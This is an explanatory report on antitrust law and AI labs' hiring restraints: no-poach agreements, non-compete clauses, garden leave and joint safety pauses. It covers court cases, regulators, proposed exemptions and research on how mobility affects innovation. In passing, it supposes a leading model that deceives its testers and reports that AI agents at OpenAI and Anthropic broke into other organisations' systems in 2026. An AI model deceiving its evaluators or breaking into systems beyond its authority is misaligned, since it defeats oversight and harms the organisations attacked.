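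Eduardo Lopez was sentenced to prison after being convicted of fixing home nurses' pay in Las Vegas, according to Mondaq. The jury also convicted him of fraud, so the sentence was not for wage-fixing alone. Abigail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, took the verdict to show that "the agreement is the crime". Steptoe notes that the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all pursued such cases. In *A Decade Of No-Poach Antitrust Enforcement Offers Three Lessons*, from November 2026, the lawyer James Fredricks wrote that the threat of prosecution was still real, but that no-hire terms are often a legitimate part of a larger collaboration.

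### No-poach terms inside larger deals

Federal appeals courts have distinguished naked from ancillary agreements in several cases. In *Eichorn v. AT&T* (2001), AT&T had sold a subsidiary and promised not to hire the subsidiary's better-paid staff for 245 days. The court allowed the agreement because a buyer would pay less for a company whose staff the seller could immediately take back.

*Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021) concerned two agencies that supply travelling nurses to hospitals. When AMN had more requests than it could fill, it passed some to Aya, which promised not to solicit AMN's employees. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, found that the promise made this cooperation possible, so it applied the rule of reason. It ruled for AMN because Aya had not shown enough harm to competition. The companies did not have to prove that they had chosen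 the least restrictive term.

McDonald's franchise contracts stopped restaurants from hiring each other's workers. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), the Seventh Circuit revived a claim that this was illegal per se, which a lower court had thrown out. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that a franchise is a lawful joint business, but that McDonald's still had to show that the no-poach term helped the business work. It also criticised the lower court for treating benefits to customers as a justification for harm to workers.

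The FTC has also challenged such terms. In February 2026 it finalized an order against Adamas, a company that supplies concierges and cleaners to luxury buildings in New Jersey and New York City. Adamas had barred its customers from hiring its workers directly. The FTC claimed that a much less restrictive term could have protected any legitimate interest Adamas had, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Continues Commitment to Enforcement Actions to Cease Alleged Unfair Labor-Market Practices*.

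### Non-compete clauses and acqui-hires

A lab can also try to keep people by putting non-compete clauses in their contracts, but California has refused to enforce most of these since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered clauses that workers signed in other states, and workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. This is why OpenAI and Meta can hire each other's Californian staff at almost any time. The main exception is for owners who sell their business. A founder who sells a start-up outright can agree not to compete with the buyer, but the exception may not apply to a founder who joins a larger company as part of a licensing deal.

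In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-compete clauses across the country. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule that August, before it took effect, and the FTC stopped defending it in September 2025. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, prefers to challenge clauses case by case. The agency has since made a pet cremation company stop enforcing its clauses against nearly 1,800 employees, according to the National Law Review. Outside California, the law still varies from state to state. In 2025 Florida let employers impose non-compete clauses or garden leave of up to four years on well-paid staff.

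Regulators have also begun to examine acqui-hires, which can remove a competitor without a formal takeover. In the United States, companies must report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them, but they usually don't have to report hiring a start-up's leaders and taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. A regulator may therefore treat hiring a whole team as a takeover, even though it encourages companies to compete for the same people individually.

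### Europe, Britain and Australia

An agreement between two Californian labs would also affect staff in London, Paris or Zurich, where several labs have offices. PYMNTS's *Cartel Enforcement Moves Into the Labor Market* describes 2025 as a year of landmark decisions on both sides of the Atlantic. In June the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, its first decision against a labour market cartel. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018. Their shareholder agreement limited the hiring of certain employees, and the companies later extended this to a general understanding not to approach each other's staff. The fine also covered sharing sensitive information and dividing up national markets, so it doesn't show what the penalty for the no-poach agreement alone would have been.

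The Commission did not object to the stake itself, but rejected it as a justification for the wider agreement. Google owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it for researchers. By the same reasoning, the two companies could not use that investment to justify a general agreement not to hire from each other.

In September 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for employers on no-poach agreements, wage-fixing and the exchange of information about pay. Informal understandings count as agreements, as they do in the United States, and a company that breaks competition law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Earlier that year the CMA had fined four sports broadcasters a total of £4.2 million for sharing information about freelancers' pay.

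Australian competition law exempts terms of employment, which leaves room for some no-poach and wage-fixing agreements. In March 2025, the government announced that it would close this gap from 2027 and ban non-compete clauses for workers below a high-income threshold. The Silicon Valley case has become part of the public debate in Australia. The New Daily (2026) cites Gibson's estimate and argues that if employers could hold down pay in such a dynamic industry, they could do it elsewhere.

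### Four cases for AI labs

Suppose two labs with no joint project agree not to cold-call each other's researchers, as in the Silicon Valley case. The labs could not defend themselves by saying researchers remained free to apply, although a criminal jury might be sympathetic if many people still moved. If the two labs together employed 1,000 researchers who would otherwise earn $2 million a year each, and the agreement lowered their pay by 5.6% for two years, the researchers would lose $224 million. Triple damages would be $672 million.

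A few people could lose much more. In the earlier example of a star researcher whom only two labs valued highly, an agreement between those labs would cut the winning offer from just over $60 million to just over $3 million. The 5.6% estimate comes from ordinary software companies with fixed pay bands, so it may be a poor guide to what a star researcher would lose.

The legal analysis changes if the labs have a genuine joint safety project. Suppose each lends ten researchers for a year to build tests for dangerous capabilities, and promises not to hire the other's ten until six months after the project ends. This resembles the term in *Aya*. The labs can argue that neither would send its best people if the other could recruit them during the project. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a limit on 20 people would probably do little harm in a market of 1,000 or more. A promise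 that covered both labs' entire research staff would be far harder to defend, because the project doesn't need it. It is less clear whether greater safety could itself justify the term, because the rule of reason weighs benefits to competition.

The labs would also have less official advice than before. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and lawyers were still expecting a replacement in May 2026, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Californian courts might refuse to enforce a broad no-hire term even if federal law allowed it. In 2007, one rejected a consulting firm's ban on a client hiring its staff, partly because it covered employees who had never worked for that client.

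A lab that decides alone not to recruit from another, whether to preserve a friendship or to avoid a bidding war, does not violate Section 1, because there is no agreement. Amodei's refusal to match outside offers is lawful for the same reason. But if he and OpenAI promised each other not to match outside offers, their agreement would resemble the old ban on bidding wars between Lucasfilm and Pixar.

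A lab takes a legal risk when it talks to a rival about not recruiting each other's staff. A court can infer an agreement from the two labs' behaviour, especially if each stopped recruiting only after their leaders had spoken and would have lost out by stopping alone. Proposing an agreement is risky even if the rival refuses. Palm turned Apple down, so the two companies had no agreement, but the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition.

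Long garden leave is also a decision by one lab, but it binds the lab's own employees, and its legality depends mainly on where they work. A Californian lab can pay people to stay at home, but it can't easily stop them from resigning and joining a rival. British courts will enforce garden leave and non-compete clauses if they last no longer than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as its secrets. Google DeepMind has reportedly used restrictions of up to a year for some staff in Britain. A court could find that a researcher's knowledge goes out of date sooner than that, because AI methods change quickly.

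Garden leave could also raise an antitrust problem if a dominant lab used it to keep scarce researchers idle. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often sceptical of antitrust enforcement, discusses complaints that companies hoard talent and warns against assuming that any practice economists don't understand must be an attempt at monopoly. A lab may want its secrets to become outdated before a researcher joins a rival. That defence would be much weaker if several labs agreed on the same long period of leave, because each would then be helping the others to keep their staff.

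## Whether a safety purpose could make such an agreement lawful

Two labs that had promised not to hire from each other could argue in court that bidding for researchers speeds up a dangerous race, so ending it makes everybody safer. In the United States this defence would probably fail even if the judge believed it. A hiring restriction is more likely to be lawful if it is a small part of a joint safety project, or if Congress or a union that represents the researchers approves it.

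### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public.

The Court refused to consider whether the society was right about the danger, because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition serves the public. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is a good idea. Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for competition has to persuade Congress. The Court took a similar view of a labour market in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it refused to review limits on college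 athletes' benefits more leniently just because the colleges claimed social aims.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the labs. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The labs would therefore have to rely on the size of the possible harm, and the 1978 decision sets no level of danger above which the rule changes.

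They could also argue that a truce leads to safer models, which are better products. The engineers made a similar claim about the quality of their work. The Seventh Circuit also warned in the McDonald's case that a benefit to customers may not excuse a harm to workers.

### Which joint pauses carry the most risk

Felstead analyzes agreements to pause development, which courts could treat as limits on output. He considers four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other labs stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet safety thresholds. The last column of the table applies the four versions to hiring.

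| Design | What the labs do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Equivalent for hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Each lab decides alone not to recruit from a paused lab |
| Pausing agreement | Labs promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Labs promise each other not to recruit |
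| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | More defensible, but one lab's failed test still stops the others | Each lab promises the auditor not to recruit from a paused lab |
| Legal requirement | Labs pause because the law requires it | None | The law forbids the recruiting |

Courts disagree about arrangements between competitors that use the same third party. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates through shared software. Each casino allegedly knew that its rivals were also giving the software supplier private data. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025.

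A pause works only if labs commit to it, tell each other about failed tests, check that the others have stopped, and punish any that haven't. Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but labs could break it more easily.

Labs could monitor a hiring truce more easily than a limit on training runs, because researchers usually announce their new jobs, whereas training runs are secret. But the truce would not be much safer legally, because plaintiffs could also see that researchers had stopped moving between labs, and might then obtain the executives' emails, as they did in the Silicon Valley case.

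On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it came out. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down alone. But they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the public endorsements amounted to an agreement.

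### Why a hiring truce is harder to defend than a pause

A joint pause stops the activity the labs consider dangerous, and it can end when they have fixed the problem. A hiring truce, by contrast, lets every lab keep training as fast as it likes. It makes AI safer only if less recruiting eases the pressure on the labs and they use the respite to be careful. It also has no obvious end date.

Such an agreement hurts employees first, and they can show their losses more easily than customers can. Subscribers who sue over a slowdown must show that they would have had better models without it. In a separate case this year, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would have existed, Legal 500 reports. Researchers could estimate what a truce had cost them, as Gibson did for the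 Silicon Valley agreements.

Labs could tie a no-poach agreement more closely to safety by applying it only while a lab has paused training. The others would not recruit from that lab, so it could pause without fear of losing staff to them. But a hiring restriction can be ancillary only to a lawful agreement. If the labs agreed to pause together and a court found that agreement illegal, the restriction would have no lawful agreement to support. If one lab paused alone, there would be no joint project for the restriction to serve.

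### Routes under existing law

A narrow no-hire term has the best chance of being lawful in a real joint safety project, such as the earlier example of two labs that lend each other ten researchers. The safety purpose helps because it gives the labs work to do together, not because a judge would weigh safety against lost pay. The project would have to go further than the 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which hardly needed a limit on hiring because each lab ran its own tests on the other's public models. Sending researchers to work on a rival's unreleased model would better justify such a limit, though a confidentiality agreement might be enough without it.

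The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research extra protection by requiring courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. In the earlier example of a truce that cost researchers $224 million, the limit would save the labs $448 million.

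A truce alone would not qualify, however, because it involves no joint research. The act also excludes agreements that allocate a market between competitors, which could rule out a broad no-hire promise even within a joint project. Felstead thinks the act probably covers joint safety tests but may not cover pauses, because the act also excludes limits on supplying products.

Professional standards are a third possibility. Doctors and lawyers restrict their own conduct through bodies such as the American Medical Association, and the Supreme Court has sometimes judged such rules more leniently. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* sets out three conditions for this treatment. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect price or output, and it must correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work. The paper argues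 that a ban on building unsafe AI could plausibly meet all three, but doesn't claim that a court would uphold the ban.

A rule against joining a rival lab would almost certainly fail the second condition, because it directly affects what researchers can earn. A rule against helping any lab that lacks basic safeguards would also restrict some job moves, but it would be easier to defend because the reason for it is connected with the work itself.

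Labs could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which tells companies how the department may respond. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although a court might find it persuasive. Labs might get a useful answer about a joint project with a limited no-hire term. If they asked about a no-hire agreement with no joint project, they would be telling prosecutors that they plan to do something the department treats as a crime.

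Stanley Woodward, head of the department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

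### The 2026 inquiry into new guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry in early 2026 to help them replace their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In its announcement, the Justice Department asked which new business models need guidance and gave "labor collaborations" as one example. Hiring is therefore within the inquiry's scope, but the agencies have not said they would protect any restriction on it.

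The old guidelines had "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies considered unlikely to do harm. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research with at least three independent rivals. Neither applied to agreements that were illegal per se, so a bare no-poach agreement would have been outside both. Felstead doubts that such limits would help frontier labs much. He suggests a specific safe harbour for safety research, or a statement that the agencies would judge such research under the rule of reason.

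By July 2026 the comment period was over and the agencies had issued no replacement for the old guidelines (aicentral, *The “Safety” Cartel*). Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but it covers how companies should control their own use of the technology (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026) and doesn't replace the old guidelines.

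### What Congress could do

Congress could make a hiring truce lawful by explicitly exempting it from antitrust law. It passed a similar exemption in 2004 for the national system that matches trainee doctors with hospitals, after trainees sued, claiming that the system held down their pay. Hospitals are still barred from agreeing on what to pay trainees.

Two proposals would relax antitrust law for AI safety work, but neither mentions hiring. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the joint-research statute to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a general exemption for safety work would probably not protect a no-poach agreement.

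In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to create an exemption through defence legislation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would instead make developers publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent checks. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the Act's co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said parts of the wider AI package could reach a vote in December. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would let a judge halt a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As the press describes them, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's bill would let labs restrict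 hiring.

If a law required every frontier lab to pause at the same danger level, the labs would have much less need for a truce. They would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement, and a researcher who wanted to keep training more capable models would have no American frontier lab to go to.

### Collective action by employees

Workers have more freedom to act together than their employers do. Since 1914, federal antitrust law has exempted workers who organise to improve their pay and conditions, and the FTC published its interpretation of this exemption in January 2025. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover researchers who jointly refused to do capability work, as the pledge proposed in May 2026 would require. Researchers who refused because the work was unsafe would have a better claim to the exemption than those who wanted to slow the whole industry. Any claim would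 be weaker if executives organised the pledge, since the exemption exists for workers. Executives and workers can easily mix, as Amodei's signature on the July letter shows.

Researchers could agree to limits on their own movement. American sports leagues restrict when players can change teams, and courts generally allow this if the restrictions result from bargaining with the players' union. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) that antitrust law leaves room for such bargaining. AI labs could negotiate similar limits if a union represented researchers at several of them. The union would probably want something in return, such as a guaranteed share of revenue or a right to halt dangerous work. A negotiated agreement would protect employees better than a secret truce, but the researchers with the best outside offers would have the least reason to join.

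### The case against exemptions

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading labs want protection from competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share his worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Mondaq article also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

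Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if regulators accept safety as an excuse for weaker competition, other industries will ask them to accept other social goals. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not publish a count, so their answers show a range of opinion but do not measure how common each view is among experts generally.

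Supporters of an exemption reply that legal uncertainty alone can deter useful cooperation. At least some labs do not seem deterred. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, Perfil reports. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing to stop training, so a lab could be willing to do the first without legal protection and still need it for the second.

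The objections apply more strongly to hiring truces than to pauses. A lab that pauses gives up sales, at least for a while, so pausing is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. A hiring truce saves the labs money immediately, so a lab with no interest in safety would have just as much reason to ask for one.

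## Would less competition for researchers make AI safer?

If governments allowed labs to restrain hiring, the restraint would make AI safer only by slowing dangerous work or by giving a careful lab more time that it used well. The best evidence on the effects of such restraints comes from other industries, and most of it was collected for other purposes.

### Four ways to restrain hiring

The leading labs could sign a no-poach agreement, or governments could enforce non-compete clauses. Labs could also put departing researchers on long garden leave, which keeps them on the payroll but makes them wait before joining a rival. Governments could cap researchers' pay or tax very high pay. The table lists the likely effects, most of which are inferences.

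| Effect on | No-poach agreement | Non-compete clauses | Long garden leave | Cap or tax on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead | Longer if people would have left the front-runner, shorter if they would have joined it | The same | Rivals gain know-how months later | A cap stops followers from outbidding the leader, a tax hardly matters |
| Number of contenders | Staff can still found start-ups | Fewer start-ups | Start-ups begin later | More start-ups if founders' shares are exempt |
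| Money for chips | Lower pay frees some | Lower pay frees some | The lab pays people who do no work | A cap frees some, a tax does not |
| Safety hiring | Careful labs can't recruit from other members | Slower everywhere | Slower everywhere | Nonprofits and universities can compete better |
| Staff leverage | Much weaker | Much weaker | Somewhat weaker | Staff can still leave, and have less unearned pay to lose |
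| Labs abroad | Can hire from every member | Can hire if local courts ignore the clause | Usually have to wait too | Can outbid domestic labs |

Garden leave may protect a lab's methods better than its length suggests. If a recruit's knowledge of those methods lost half its value every six months, it would be worth only a quarter as much after a year's wait. Damien Couture, a London trader whose former employer sued him for joining a rival, makes a similar point about non-compete clauses in The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). He supports clauses of up to a year, but thinks that what people remember after that is skill and experience, too imprecise to count as confidential information.

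Long waits between jobs also slow the whole field a little, because researchers do nothing useful during them. If a tenth of working researchers changed labs each year and each waited a year in between, about 9% of all researchers would be idle at any time. In the earlier example of two labs, that would make research about 4% slower.

Restraints would free some money for chips, but this would probably have a small effect too. Gibson found that the Silicon Valley agreements lowered salaries by 5.6%. If a truce lowered Anthropic's stock-based pay by as much, the company would have saved about $120 million in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of its spending on compute. That much extra compute would make a lab in the example less than 1% faster. Gibson's less reliable estimate for stock bonuses, a 40% reduction, would imply a speedup of about 6%. But these savings would be in shares, which a lab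 would have to sell to buy chips.

A tax on pay would mainly change who gets the money. Suppose labs owed a 50% tax on any part of a researcher's pay above $10 million. Suppose also that one lab valued a researcher at $100 million and its only serious rival valued them at $60 million. The rival would still spend up to $60 million, but the researcher would get only about $43 million of that and the government about $17 million. The first lab would still hire the researcher, at the same total cost.

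If pay were capped at $10 million, two labs competing for a researcher could make the same offer, and the researcher would choose on other grounds, such as chips, colleagues or trust in the managers. Sports leagues cap pay to keep teams evenly matched, but a cap might make AI labs less evenly matched, because a lab that has fallen behind, as Meta had in 2025, could no longer use high pay to make up for weaker models. Employers would also look for ways around the cap. When the European Union limited bankers' bonuses in 2014, banks raised fixed salaries.

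### What non-compete laws did to innovation

In 1999, the law professor Ronald Gilson made the best-known argument for free movement between employers. In the 1970s, Silicon Valley and Route 128, a highway lined with technology companies near Boston, were both leading centres of electronics. Silicon Valley then pulled far ahead. Gilson thought this was because California did not enforce non-compete clauses and Massachusetts did, so Californian engineers could take what they knew to new employers and start-ups. But he compared only two places, and they differed in other ways. For example, many Route 128 companies made minicomputers, and personal computers destroyed that market.

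Michigan is a better test because it changed its law, apparently by accident. When the state rewrote its antitrust statute in 1985, it also repealed an old ban on non-compete clauses. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to trace inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce such clauses. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, and the drop was larger among those who specialised in narrow fields, as many AI researchers do. Marx and other colleagues later found that more inventors left Michigan for other states after the change.

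*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined every change in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014, most of which came from court decisions. It scored how easily employers in each state could enforce non-compete clauses, then compared patenting before and after a state's first change with patenting elsewhere. It weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, so that important inventions counted more. An average increase in enforceability reduced this measure by 16–18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years, and the number of top patents fell at least as sharply as the number of others.

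Supporters of non-compete clauses argue that companies invest more in research when they know their staff can't take the results to a rival. Johnson and colleagues found that listed companies did spend more on research and other intangible investments after the law became stricter, but produced fewer patents. Inventors changed jobs less often, and fewer new companies started. Patenting that drew on other companies' knowledge fell twice as much as other patenting, which suggests that ideas were spreading more slowly.

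Tighter laws reduced innovation overall rather than just moving it to other states. Johnson and colleagues estimate that if every state tightened its law by an average amount, a typical field of technology would produce 23% less by the same measure. If one state tightened its law alone, the loss within that state would be 18%. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, used a different source to identify the changes in law and found effects of similar size.

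These studies measure what the law allowed, not what each inventor's contract contained. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* notes that many workers in states that enforce noncompetes have never signed one. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at frontier labs, which keep much of their best work secret. Johnson and colleagues checked whether companies were just swapping patents for secrecy and found no sign of it, but their data end before the current AI boom.

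Ferrés, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Anti-Poaching Agreements, Corporate Hiring, and Innovation*, which compared companies in the Silicon Valley no-poach agreements with similar companies outside them. The members advertised more jobs and innovated more while the agreements lasted, and innovated less after they ended. Muthukrishnan believes that the benefits of a stable staff far outweigh any loss from slower exchange of knowledge, and that the same is true of non-compete clauses.

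Both results could be right. Apple and Google were protected from each other's recruiting but could still hire from hundreds of companies outside the agreements, so they kept their own know-how while gaining other companies'. A stricter state law binds every company, so none gets that advantage. The companies in the Silicon Valley agreements may also have done unusually well in those years for other reasons, such as Apple's launch of the iPhone in 2007. But if Ferrés and colleagues are right, a hiring truce among the leading AI labs could speed up those labs and leave the rest of the field behind.

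### When slower innovation is a benefit

Economists usually consider lost innovation bad for society because inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent. Customers get better products, and other inventors get ideas to build on. A law that reduces patenting by 16% therefore probably harms society more than it harms the companies.

Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would also count the harm it could do to people other than the inventor. If that harm is larger than the benefits to others, slower capability work is a gain, and evidence that non-compete clauses slow innovation becomes a reason to support them. If AI research slowed by as much as patenting did, a year's progress would take a little over 14 months.

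If restraints on competition for researchers slowed AI development, they would slow safety work too, because safety researchers also learn from colleagues who have worked elsewhere. The patent studies provide no evidence that restraints would slow capability work more than safety work. If both slowed equally, labs would reach each dangerous level of capability later but know no more about safety when they got there. The delay would still give governments time to prepare.

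Restraints may also change which ideas researchers pursue. According to Johnson and colleagues, a study of medical devices by Xiao (2022) found that stricter enforcement encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged those that departed from it. In AI, researchers might put more effort into enlarging current models and less into finding designs that are easier to understand or control.

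Restraints such as non-compete clauses also help labs keep secrets for longer, so a lab gains more from discovering something first. In Gan's race model, labs hurry mainly because a head start improves their chances of winning. If non-compete clauses made each month of head start more valuable, labs might race harder even though know-how spread more slowly. The rise in research spending that Johnson and colleagues found is consistent with this.

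### Google DeepMind's garden leave

Among frontier labs, London-based Google DeepMind comes closest to testing a long wait between jobs. Some of its British employees have to spend six months on paid leave after they resign, and a smaller number up to a year, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*. One former employee complained that no one wants to sign a recruit who can't start for a year, which is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who moved to Microsoft, told people not to sign such contracts.

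Edward Hughes waited three months before he could start work at Inherent, an AI company he co-founded in London. Inherent coordinated a letter in which more than 20 founders asked the British government to restrict non-compete clauses, long notice periods and garden leave. Jacomo Corbo, a founder of PhysicsX, told The Irish Times that he is negotiating over a recruit's 15-month non-compete clause and has considered hiring more people in the United States instead. Such contract terms therefore seem to delay new companies and push some jobs abroad, though founders who want the rules changed have reason to stress the harm.

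Garden leave has not stopped people from leaving DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two. Of those who left in the most recent year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

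Those figures don't show that garden leave failed. They cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including Californians who can leave at once, and even more people might have left London without it. They also don't show whether rivals learned less from people who had waited. Long leave may also put people off joining. DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. However, rivals were expanding there at the same time, and Zeki also points to DeepMind's stricter publishing rules, which include a six-month embargo on some papers. Comparing London staff with Californian staff who do similar work would reveal more.

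Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that large companies use garden leave to keep scarce researchers idle and away from rivals, and they recommend limiting it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* objects that their data show only that one group of software companies kept more skilled staff after the Supreme Court weakened patent protection. The idle researchers and lost discoveries come from their model's assumptions. If Wu and Qian are still right, garden leave slows the field. They consider that a harm, but someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might not.

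Britain may soon provide better evidence. The government announced in October 2026 that it would restrict non-compete clauses across the whole economy, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), with details due in early 2027. The law firm considers notice periods and garden leave obvious candidates for a wider consultation. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, favours a ban for workers below a salary threshold and a time limit for those above it. Most frontier researchers would probably be above the threshold, so the limit would shorten their wait to join a rival but not remove it. The government wants to help start-ups hire, and if it succeeds, DeepMind's know-how should reach London rivals sooner.

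### A longer lead against the freedom to leave

The best argument for restricting competition for researchers is that it would give the leading lab more time for safety work before rivals catch up. Suppose that lab is six months ahead and finds that its new model deceives its testers. If rivals can hire its researchers, they may catch up in three months, and the leading lab may release the model before it is ready.

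Less competition for researchers would protect the front-runner's lead only if hiring moves know-how away from the front-runner. In 2025 and 2026, hiring often moved know-how toward it. Zeki counted 22 arrivals at Anthropic for each departure in 2025, and 5.7 at OpenAI, compared with 3 at Meta. These ratios partly reflect how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were growing. Still, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index for much of 2026, and Google DeepMind, one of its closest rivals, was losing more people to Anthropic than to any other company. A no-poach agreement would have stopped those hires, so it might have shortened Anthropic's lead. The argument fits Meta's poaching from OpenAI in 2025 much better.

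A longer lead also improves safety only if the leading lab spends the extra time on safety. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for weeks, but only after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A lab with a longer lead might pause for longer, or it might use the lead to win customers or to automate its own research before anyone could catch up. Its rivals may also become less careful, since players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind.

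The best argument against a hiring truce is that it protects whichever lab is ahead when it begins, and that lab need not be a careful one. Google was ahead in early April 2026, and Anthropic was ahead in August. If the protected lab is careless, the truce also makes it harder for its staff to do anything about it. Jan Leike could take his work from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 because nothing prevented Anthropic from hiring him. Anthropic was itself founded by a group of employees who left OpenAI to start a rival. A no-poach agreement would not have stopped them, but an enforceable non-compete clause could have delayed them or kept them at OpenAI.

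Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of non-compete clauses lowers workers' pay and makes them less likely to change jobs. It also affects workers in neighboring states, who have fewer jobs to move to. Safety researchers at a lab that had not signed a truce could therefore lose bargaining power too.

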